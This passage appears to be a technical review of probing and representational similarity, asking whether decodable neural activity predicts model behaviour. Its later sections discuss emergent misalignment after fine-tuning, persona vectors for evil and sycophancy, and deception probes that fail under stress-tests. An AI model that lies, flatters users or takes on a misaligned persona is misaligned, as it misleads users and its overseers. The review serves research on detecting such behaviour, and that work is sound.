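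The comparison requires no intervention, but without one it can't rule out a common cause, such as a lapse of attention that weakens the pattern in the object region and separately causes the mistake. It can also miss areas that behavior depends on. Patterns in the early visual areas didn't differ between correct and incorrect trials, but behavior surely depends on these areas, since the object region gets much of its input from them. The result also depends on which behavior is measured. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* compared brain activity with people's judgments of how similar shapes looked, and found a match in only one of the two parts of the object region. Williams and colleagues had found the link with correct categorization in the other part.

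Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*, describe a more quantitative test. A linear classifier with weights w and offset $w_0$ separates two categories with a flat boundary, and the distance of a representation x from that boundary is

$$\frac{|w^{\top}x+w_0|}{\|w\|}$$

According to signal detection theory, a standard model of perceptual decisions, evidence close to the decision boundary is ambiguous, so people should take longer to decide about it. If the brain bases its decision on the same activity as the classifier, reaction times should be shorter when that activity is farther from the classifier's boundary.

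Carlson and others had confirmed this for 92 pictures of animate and inanimate things. Distances in the inferior temporal cortex correlated negatively with reaction times, even though the scans and the reaction times came from different people. Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015), in *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, repeated the test with 24 pictures and magnetic recordings, which track brain activity millisecond by millisecond. The category could be decoded from 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared and was easiest to decode between 120 and 240 milliseconds, well before the average response at 469 milliseconds. Distances correlated with reaction times at many points from 60 milliseconds onward.

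The same participants did a task in which they ignored the picture and classified a letter printed on it as a vowel or a consonant. Their reaction times to the letters did not correlate with the distances, so pictures near the boundary didn't simply slow every response. Distances recorded during the letter task still predicted how quickly people categorized the pictures, which makes it unlikely that the correlation came from preparing to press a button.

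The evidence that the brain uses this information is suggestive but incomplete. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the correlation disappeared from 160 to 180 milliseconds, in the middle of the best period for decoding, and it came mostly from the animate pictures. Some animals may look more typical than others, which could make them both easier to decode and quicker to categorize. A missing correlation would also be inconclusive. As Ritchie and Carlson point out, the brain might use the information nonlinearly, which distance from a flat boundary wouldn't capture. *Rapid inversion of singleton distractor representations underlies learned attentional suppression* applies the method to single trials by relating each trial's distance to its reaction time. The engineer could similarly test whether the model gives more extreme probabilities for prompts farther from a failure probe's boundary.

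### Control tasks for probes

Researchers probing language models first had to establish that a probe's accuracy reflected the representation and not the probe's own learning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

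They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it could memorize nearly all the meaningless labels. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorize the meaningless labels.

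*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is too unlike language. The task always gives "love" the same label, even though the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. The best strategy is therefore to memorize each word's label, so the control may be a poor baseline for properties that depend on context.

A control works better when it targets the most likely confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning would produce a correct answer when inserted into a run without that reasoning. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could succeed from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of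 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The engineer needs a similar control. If a model fails mostly on arithmetic, a failure probe may only be detecting arithmetic. Shuffling the failure labels within each type of prompt shows how much the probe detects beyond the type. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but the model may not use what it encodes.

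### Removing a decodable property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by erasing a property and watching the output. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on from every representation, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than guessing the most common label. For a probe with a single weight vector w, each step replaces the representation h with

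$$h-\frac{w^{\top}h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

and the final result goes into the model's original readout. Removing any directions can do damage, so as a control they removed the same number of random ones. They also gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, to check that the loss came from the property itself and not from others that disappeared with it.

The study applied the method to BERT's last hidden layer, which has 768 neurons. The intact model identified about 94% of the words when they were visible in the input.

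| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
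| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe decoded the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Removing information about named entities did hurt it, although the probe for them was only 7 points more accurate than guessing.

The result for grammatical dependency is much weaker than the drop in accuracy from 94% to 7% suggests, because the procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing random ones lowered accuracy almost as much. When BERT predicted masked words, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal. The evidence for coarse part of speech is much stronger. Removing its 264 directions lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with less than 5 for random directions, and restoring the labels raised accuracy to 97%.

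Elazar and colleagues also report no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction (rank correlation 0.09). But with only six properties, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The phrase-boundary result is more convincing evidence that a model can fail to use a decodable property.

A removal with no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the property, either. The procedure stops when linear probes fail, but a nonlinear readout may still use what remains. In the earlier exclusive-or example, a linear probe is at chance from the start, so the procedure would remove nothing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

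Even with a linear readout, removing the probe's direction may leave the property intact. Suppose neuron 1 carries s + n and neuron 2 carries only n, where s is the class (−1 or 1) and n is noise between −0.4 and 0.4. The network outputs the sign of neuron 1, which is always s. The best linear probe subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves both neurons with s/2 + n, which always has the same sign as s. The output therefore stays the same, even though it depends only on s. To remove the class information, a researcher would have to remove (1, 0), the direction in which the class averages differ, or keep removing directions as Elazar and colleagues did.

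*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the probe's direction for linear discriminant analysis as $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes. This direction matches that of $\Delta\mu$ only when $\Delta\mu$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_W$.

### The probing debate in 2026

Few researchers now argue that a network uses information just because a probe can decode it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with the argument that a probe's accuracy is not evidence for or against use. A 2022 review by Belinkov collected the recurring criticisms of probing and recommended interventions to support any claim about use. Recent work examines where decodability and use differ.

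*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asks a language model whether one event causes another, then asks the question in reverse. A linear probe can recover the direction of causation from the model's hidden state even when its yes-or-no answer doesn't express it. A model may therefore fail because of how it converts its hidden state into an answer, and two models could encode a problem equally well while only one answers it correctly.

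Decodability may also be a poor guide to which layer to intervene on. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that spatial and symbolic problems could be distinguished almost perfectly at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, but interventions had their main effect around layer 5. A probe limited to one direction narrowed the search only to layers 0 to 15. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a similar gap between what can be decoded and what is used in small models of nested brackets, where researchers can compute the true mechanism. The models depended on specific attention pathways, not on everything a probe could decode.

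*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared a truthfulness probe with the features found by a sparse autoencoder within a single layer. A sparse autoencoder breaks activity into many features, few of them active at once. The features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's answers. Accounting for how the features were activated helped find more of the important ones, but confirming their role still required an intervention.

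*Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes reverse probes, which predict the representation from a set of properties. They help interpret similarity scores by estimating how much each property contributes to the geometry. Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature was perfectly decodable but explained only about 5% of the variance, so it could hardly affect CKA. A removal test estimates how much a property contributes to the output. A high CKA is informative about behavior to the extent that the same properties contribute to both the geometry and the output.

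### Robust image classifiers: a difference in the readout

When two real networks disagree, the cause may be in their representations or in their readouts. Klabunde and colleagues tried to separate these in their study of image classifiers trained on perturbed photographs. They compared seven convolutional architectures, including ResNet-50 and VGG-16, at several limits on perturbation size. Each comparison used the last hidden layer of two networks with the same limit. On ImageNet, pairs with a higher limit had more similar representations but agreed less in their predictions.

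Part of the fall in agreement comes from lower accuracy. ResNet-50 was 75.8% accurate without perturbed training and 62.8% accurate with the strongest perturbation. Two networks that were right independently of each other would both be right on 57% of photographs at the first accuracy and 39% at the second. Klabunde and colleagues show that the accuracies would have allowed much higher agreement than they observed, but they also note that agreement rose relative to the possible range. Measuring error consistency would show more clearly whether the networks' mistakes became less alike. Still, the increase in representational similarity did not produce an increase in agreement.

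The networks may have disagreed on some photographs because they represented them differently, which a high average similarity could hide. In the most robust networks, however, neighbor overlap was the only similarity measure that was lower for these photographs, and by less than one neighbor in ten.

The researchers then tested the remaining possibility, the classification layers, by training new ones on the same representations. Agreement rose above that of networks with ordinary training, except in pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new layer performed poorly. The new layers were less accurate than the old ones, which would normally reduce agreement, so accuracy can't explain the increase.

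Each network computes its class scores as Wh plus a constant, where h is the representation of a photograph and W contains the weights of the classification layer. This experiment changed only W and the constant, so the representations must already have contained enough common information for the networks to agree. The networks originally disagreed because their classification layers read out that information differently.

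The experiment doesn't fully rule out the representations as a source of disagreement. Suppose networks X and Y learn a label that feature a predicts well and features b and c predict to some degree. If the original readouts rely on b and c, the networks will often disagree. New readouts that rely on a will agree on every input, even though the representations still differ in the feature that the original readouts used. Stitching one network's representations into the other's original classification layer would test for this.

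It is also unclear why the original readouts differed. Klabunde and colleagues suspect that these final layers had not finished converging, because earlier layers settle first and leave the last one little time to adapt. But the original readouts were trained on perturbed photographs and the new ones on the standard training set, which could also explain the change. Either way, the engineer cares about agreement between the original readouts, because the second model will keep its own.

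### Language models on reasoning problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for similar gaps in 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Most analyses use activity at the last token of the prompt in the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. The "decision point" is the first layer at which a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly.

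| Measurement | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CKA on hard problems (solved by 0 to 4 models) | 0.897 | 0.830 on easy ones (solved by 10 to 14) |
| CKA before the decision point | 0.875 | 0.274 after it |
| Correctness probe applied to a different model | 66% accurate | 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome |
| Answers changed by removing the probe's directions | 1.5% to 5.5% | No removal of random directions |

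Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode problems similarly but solve them differently, and that the models' shared information about correctness has little effect on their answers. Both conclusions may be true, but each of the four results has a weakness.

The hard and easy sets contain 201 and 224 problems, far fewer than the thousands of neurons in a typical layer. Independent random activity in 4,096 neurons would score about 0.95 on either set, higher than both observed values. The chance level for real activity is lower, but it could easily differ between the sets by as much as the observed gap of 0.067. Neighbor overlap, which has a very low chance level, was also higher on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584), so chance inflation probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

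The mixture of subjects could explain the gap in CKA between the easy and hard sets. CKA responds strongly to differences between kinds of input, so it will differ between the two sets if they contain different mixes of mathematics and common sense. Within subjects, the gap was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for common sense and −0.122 for mathematics. These average 0.02, less than a third of the gap for all the problems together.

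In mathematics, CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed must work alike because there are few correct methods. But CKA may have been higher on the easy problems because there were fewer of them. If few mathematics problems were easy for these models and few science questions were hard, sample size alone would raise CKA on easy problems in mathematics and on hard questions in science. The paper gives the sizes of the sets only for all subjects combined. However, four models without instruction tuning had a higher CKA on 173 hard problems (0.962) than on 100 easy ones (0.827), the opposite of what sample size would produce.

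Over all 800 problems, pairs of randomly initialized models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Usama and Chang reasonably infer that much of the similarity comes from the architecture, but they did not compute the random baseline separately for hard and easy problems. If random models also score higher on the hard problems, then something about the prompts, such as their length, produces the difference between hard and easy problems. The proposed mechanism is that models spread their attention more evenly on hard problems and so form more generic representations. Length might explain the more even attention too, because entropy, the measure of spread, can reach higher values on longer prompts.

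CKA dropped by more than 0.40 after the decision point in 89 of the 91 pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's CKA of 0.917 in deep layers, unless the two analyses selected or paired layers differently. A low CKA in late layers also doesn't show that models reason differently. Nielsen and colleagues proved that even models with identical output probabilities can have last-layer representations that differ by a linear stretch, which lowers CKA.

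The probe beats guessing by only 3 percentage points, and that advantage may have little to do with correctness. Models do better on some subjects than on others, so a probe that detected the subject could also predict success in a second model. Shuffling the labels within each subject would test this. A probe has one weight per neuron, so applying it to a second model requires a mapping between the two models' neurons, which the paper doesn't describe.

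The removal test is the weakest part. The 1.5% figure comes from the only five problems that all 14 models solved, which gives at most 70 answers, so about one answer changed. The 5.5% figure is better supported, with eight models and 60 to 100 problems each, but without a random control it could reflect ordinary damage from the removal. The researchers removed a linear subspace at one layer, and the property can survive such a removal, as in my two-neuron example.

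Later layers could also recover the information from earlier tokens in the prompt, which the removal left intact. There is little reason to expect an answer to depend on a signal that predicts whether it will be correct. Such a signal might reflect the problem's difficulty, and a model does not need that information to solve the problem.

The figures most relevant to the engineer compare pairs of models problem by problem. CKA in the middle layers was 0.959 on problems both models got wrong, 0.935 on problems only one got right, and 0.897 on problems both got right. The first two values are so close that CKA barely separates shared failures from unshared ones, and the difference between them could come from the number of problems in each group.

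### Comparing only the directions a task needs

CKA causes part of the trouble in both studies because it includes activity irrelevant to the task. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) leave that activity out in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. For two classes, such as cats and dogs, they reduce each system's representations to 25 principal components and find the direction that best separates the classes. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable, which indicates how strongly the representation favors one class over the other. They then correlate the two systems' decision variables across images.

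The correlation is computed within each class and then averaged, because any two accurate systems separate most cats from most dogs, and that alone would produce a high correlation across classes. Among cats, the correlation measures whether both systems place the same ones closer to the dogs. The noise correction splits each system's neurons into two halves and divides the correlation between systems by the geometric mean of the two correlations between halves. If the raw correlation is 0.40 and the halves correlate at 0.6 in one system and 0.9 in the other, the corrected value is 0.40/√0.54, or about 0.54.

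This method detects the difference between X and Y that CKA missed. If the task is to report the sign of b, the decision variable in X is b. Y contains no information about b, so the correlation between its decision variable and X's is about zero. In a simulation, Qian and colleagues found that shared activity irrelevant to the task raised RSA but left decision variable correlation almost unchanged.

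In recordings from two macaques that viewed 3,200 images, the monkeys' decision variables correlated at 0.57 with each other and at an average of 0.29 with those of 43 image classifiers. More accurate classifiers tended to match the monkeys less well (correlation −0.70). The decision variables of nine classifiers trained on perturbed images correlated at 0.69 with each other but only 0.27 with the monkeys'. Klabunde and colleagues found that such robust networks agree more once they have new linear readouts. The 0.69 correlation fits that finding, since decision variable correlation also uses fitted readouts.

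It therefore has the same limitation. For X = (a, b) and its mirror image (a, −b), the fitted directions reverse the sign, so the correlation is 1 even if the original readouts disagree on every input. Reducing the data to 25 components could also discard a rare feature with little variance. The main results held with 10 and 50 components, but they concerned large, easily separated categories.

Qian and colleagues see an advantage in decision variable correlation because it ignores biases in the final decision, which can inflate error consistency. Two models that both answer "yes" too readily will share mistakes for that reason alone. This bias is a nuisance when comparing representations, but it should count here because the engineer wants to predict those mistakes. Error consistency measures how often two models fail together, and decision variable correlation can help explain why.

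### When a prediction needs an intervention

Altering the geometry that two models share can show whether it causes their similar failures or only correlates with them. The failures should change if the geometry produces them, but should remain if the models have similar geometry and similar failures only because they trained on the same texts.

To test whether a model's answers depend on the geometry that CKA measures, the engineer can find the directions that contribute most to the score and swap their values between prompts. Swapping keeps each value within its normal range, whereas setting it to zero may create activity that the model never normally produces. The engineer then counts how many answers change and compares this with the effect of swapping random directions of similar variance. If the answers hardly change, the score of 0.95 probably describes activity at that layer that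 has little effect on them, although a later layer may have compensated. If they do change, the engineer can check whether the same swap makes both models fail on the same prompts.

A prediction about more cases of the kind already tested doesn't require an intervention. A probe that detects 80% of failures on held-out prompts is useful whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects. Similarly, if CKA has predicted shared failures for held-out models from the same pool, the engineer can rely on it for another model from that pool without knowing why it works. An intervention is necessary when someone claims that two models fail for the same reason, or plans to fix a failure by editing the representation. It is also worthwhile when the conditions behind the correlation may change, for example when the second model has different training data. If the engineer only needs to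 predict behavior on next month's prompts from the same customers, running the second model on a few hundred recent prompts would be more informative than an intervention.

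## Testing forecasts on new inputs and after further training

A correlation describes outcomes a researcher has already seen, but a forecast requires committing to an outcome in advance. Before seeing the results, the researcher must write down the layer, measure and prompts, what score counts as "similar", and how the behavior is defined and judged. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) applied two rubrics to the same 547,156 answers from language models. One classed 25.4% of the answers as unsafe and the other 4.3%. A researcher who chose the rubric afterwards could make many forecasts appear correct.

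The test cases must also be new in the way the claim requires, and the forecast should do better than one made without activations.

| Claim | What to hold out | Cheaper forecast to beat |
|---|---|---|
| A model will fail on new prompts of a familiar kind | Whole prompts, with all their paraphrases | Its past failure rate on that kind of prompt |
| It will fail on an unfamiliar kind of prompt | Every prompt of that kind | Its failure rate on the kinds already tested |
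| A new model will share another model's failures | Every model in the new model's family | Accuracy, size, and how many other models fail on each prompt |
| A model will change after further training | Whole training runs, with their datasets | Its behavior before training |

A test on new inputs can easily vary the wrong feature. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to detect lies about one subject, such as history, and tested it on others. The probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly in every test. But every lie came from the same role-play template, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Since the template stayed the same when the subject changed, the probe may only have learned to recognize the template, as *Rift* acknowledges.

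### Holding out a model family

Suppose the engineer has 23 models from eight families, as in the cooperation study, which fitted and evaluated its regression on the same models. The engineer wants to forecast how far a model from a new family will share a known model's failures. A leave-one-family-out test works as follows:

1. Set aside every model in one family, say four models. The other 19 form 171 pairs.
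2. On those 171 pairs, fit a baseline regression that predicts error consistency from the two models' accuracies and sizes and whether they belong to the same family.
3. Fit a second regression that adds representational similarity. If the data must also decide the layer or the measure, use only these 171 pairs for that choice.
4. With both regressions, forecast error consistency for the 76 pairs that join a set-aside model to one of the 19. The six pairs inside the set-aside family belong to a different claim.
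5. Compare both sets of forecasts with the measured values.
6. Repeat for each family, and report all eight results as well as their average.

A model fine-tuned from another family's weights counts as a member of that family, whatever its name. Each of the 76 test pairs contains models from two different families, so similarity can't predict behavior just by indicating that two models belong to the same family.

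A suitable score compares the forecasts $\hat z_i$ with the outcomes $z_i$ in the held-out family H:

$$R^2_{\text{held-out}}=1-\frac{\sum_{i\in H}(z_i-\hat z_i)^2}{\sum_{i\in H}(z_i-\bar z_H)^2}$$

A perfect forecast has a held-out R² of 1. A score of 0 means the forecast's squared error equals that of predicting the family's average outcome every time, and a negative score means the forecast's error is larger. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes is too lenient a measure here. If the outcomes are −1, 0 and 1 and the forecasts are 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is 1 but the held-out R² is −0.5.

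Eight families are also a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random and the forecast succeeded for all eight, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate among new families would be 31%.

### Forecasting behavior from behavior

Mukherjee and colleagues show how well a forecast can do without any activations. They fine-tuned five models from four families to give unsafe advice, or to be sycophantic (to agree with users regardless of the facts), on one subject. They varied settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data, then measured how often each model showed the same behavior on other subjects. The two rates followed approximately the same line for all the models:

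$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, whose inverse stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For example, if α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe advice on 84% of medical questions would give it on about 54% of home repair questions.

The line fitted to all the models together explained at least 90% of the variance for each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main analysis. When Mukherjee and colleagues held out whole families of models, the median R² was 0.92 for sycophancy but only 0.65 for unsafe advice, and six of the 40 tests for unsafe advice gave a negative score. Some models follow a different line. When the models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

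The line also depends on which layers the training changes. The slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. A line fitted to one kind of training could therefore give inaccurate predictions for another.

This baseline requires only a few hundred questions on one subject, so an activation-based forecast about an existing model should at least match it. The baseline can't be used before fine-tuning because there is no fine-tuned model to question. At that stage, a forecast from the training data alone could save the cost of training.

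### Persona vectors

The best-known attempt at such a forecast uses persona vectors, which Chen and others introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a layer's activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one. The researcher writes one set of instructions that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it, and has the model answer the same questions under both. A second model scores the answers, and the researcher discards any that are incoherent or don't show the intended behavior. The researcher then averages the layer's activity over the tokens of each remaining answer, and takes the difference between the two groups' means:

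$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

To see whether fine-tuning has moved a model toward the trait, the researcher records its average activity before and after, and measures the change along v:

$$\text{shift}=\frac{v^{\top}(\bar h_{\text{after}}-\bar h_{\text{before}})}{\|v\|}$$

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and others found a strong correlation between this shift and how much the fine-tuned model expressed the trait. That result supports using the vector to measure the trait, but the shift can be measured only after fine-tuning, when the researcher could test the model's behavior directly. The real forecast is Chen and others' second proposal, which is to run the training data through the original model and flag datasets that produce activity far along v.

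A persona vector is a much narrower measurement than CKA or RSA, which is an advantage for this purpose. If fine-tuning moved every response the same distance toward "evil", the shift along the persona vector v would capture the whole change, but CKA between the original and fine-tuned models would still be exactly 1 because of centering. Changes that centering doesn't remove can also have little effect on CKA. In a layer whose activity spreads evenly over 100 directions, replacing one direction with unrelated activity lowers CKA only to 0.99. However, a persona vector can't detect changes in traits that the researcher didn't think to measure.

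A forecast also depends on the direction keeping its meaning as the model changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, except the one for humor, which had barely emerged by the end. Adding early vectors to the activity of the finished chat model made it express the traits more strongly. The researchers found broadly the same pattern in a second model, Apertus-8B.

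This is good evidence that something about the directions persists. However, the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. That is far above chance in thousands of dimensions, but only about 9% of an early vector's squared length lies along the final direction. Steering is also a different test from forecasting, because a model may respond to a direction that its own fine-tuning never moves it along.

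Whether fine-tuning moves a model along the vector seems to depend on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code. Low-rank adaptation, which restricts the changes to a few directions in each weight matrix, moved the model toward a misaligned persona. Training all the weights on the same data did not, and the cosine between the model's movement and the persona direction changed sign. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) lists as open questions whether persona vectors survive fine-tuning and whether they transfer between models.

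### Forecasts from the training data

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether projecting the training data can give warning of misalignment when the data contain nothing harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. As the mathematics answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. In every subject, the data's projections onto dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also rose as the answers became more wrong, so here they would have ranked the datasets roughly correctly.

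A second experiment separated how false the data were from how much harm they did. For each of 12 facts, the researchers made two datasets that asserted the same false outcome. For the first, they told a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the second, they described a world in which it was true. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. But the two kinds had similar projections on all eight persona vectors, so the projections detected the falsehood and did not indicate which dataset would do more damage.

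The researchers could better predict misalignment from how strongly the fine-tuned model still represented the true fact, which they measured with a truthfulness probe. This measure's correlation with misalignment was 0.96 for the first kind of dataset and 0.80 for the second. Both figures exclude one fact, about Pluto, that didn't fit, and the probe can be used only after fine-tuning. The correlations suggest a hypothesis to test on the next set of facts.

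*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the behavior itself. The method averages the original model's activity over the training examples, adds a multiple of this average to its activity on test questions, and measures how the answers change. The datasets looked harmless but were designed to give a model a favorite animal, leader or place. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the intended favorite.

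| Intended favorite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The forecast has the right direction in three cases and is close in two. Its average error is 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46.0 for assuming that training changes nothing. For the rate of unsafe answers after training on four other datasets, the average errors are 4.0 and 4.2 points, respectively. Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, so even this small advantage may come partly from that selection. The method uses about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it would be useful for screening if it worked with a multiple fixed in advance.

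### Forecasts for new prompts

Activity can also help to predict which prompts will draw harmful answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activity on evaluation questions before it was fine-tuned on harmful data, then used it to predict how harmless the model's answer to each question would be afterwards. The cross-validated R² was between 0.2 and 0.5, and a comparison with shuffled scores made chance a very unlikely explanation. A simpler predictor is how harmlessly the original pretrained model answers the same question, but its average correlation with the later scores was only about 0.30, or 9% of the variance. Activity therefore seems to improve predictions, at least for new questions when the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions are available for fitting. Predicting the effect of a new training run would be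 harder.

In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) forecast the average activity of an answer before the model writes its first word. They trained their forecasting models on up to 500,000 prompts and tested them on two datasets from other sources. They then compared behavior probes on the forecast activity with a simpler method, a probe on the prompt's own activity. Their nonlinear forecast of the average answer did better for all four groups of behaviors, including self-harm and deception, though some gains were small.

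Qwen2.5's activity also forecast the answer activity of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own activity did. This is encouraging for the engineer, who wants to use one model to predict another. But all three models read the same prompts, so some of the accuracy may come from the prompts' subject matter.

A weak baseline can make a forecast look better than it is. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) found that a linear probe predicted the probability of a future behavior much better than a random guess or the dataset's average. Neither baseline uses the prompt, so a text-only classifier would be a harder test. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) is a good example of how to keep the outcome out of the forecast. It predicts how steering will affect 67 behaviors using only recordings of the unsteered model. Its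 one adjustable setting is chosen by nested cross-validation that never uses the measured side effects of the behavior being forecast.

### Probes on new kinds of lie

Researchers have tested deception probes on new data more thoroughly than any other activation-based forecast. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

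In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried to keep probes from learning the quirks of one dataset. They had a language model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the model's activity for each character and found the three main directions in which the averages differed. They then gave each probe only an answer's position along these three directions. They did the same for sycophancy. On two small Llama models, the method improved results for most combinations of training and test datasets, although some probes got worse on the dataset they were trained on.

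The improvement did not carry over to a larger model. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on Llama-3.3-70B, where the three-direction probes averaged 0.639 on new datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. A single direction derived from a larger set of characters, without any labeled lies, scored 0.916. The same single-direction method scored only 0.453 on Qwen2.5-72B, which is worse than guessing.

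Al Zami and colleagues also specified several tests in advance. Their direction transferred better than directions built from randomly chosen characters, but its gain over the original cast was within the range that adding random characters produces (p = 0.165). Part of its success came from the wording of the answers, since most lies in one dataset were false denials of knowledge. Among 190 answers that all read "I do not know the answer", 78 of them lies, the direction scored 0.721 and random directions reached 0.733. The researchers then combined this direction with another for what the model knows, fixed the resulting detector, and applied it to data from an outside competition. It would have placed 16th of 30, while an ordinary supervised probe would have placed 5th.

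von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the features that probes detect instead of lies. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and compared these false answers with truthful ones. At first the truthful answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the second test, both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. In a third, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it. The table gives the AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for three earlier probes and a new one.

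| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test of this kind. The new probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its results on the characters are better evidence, because its training data did not include those characters.

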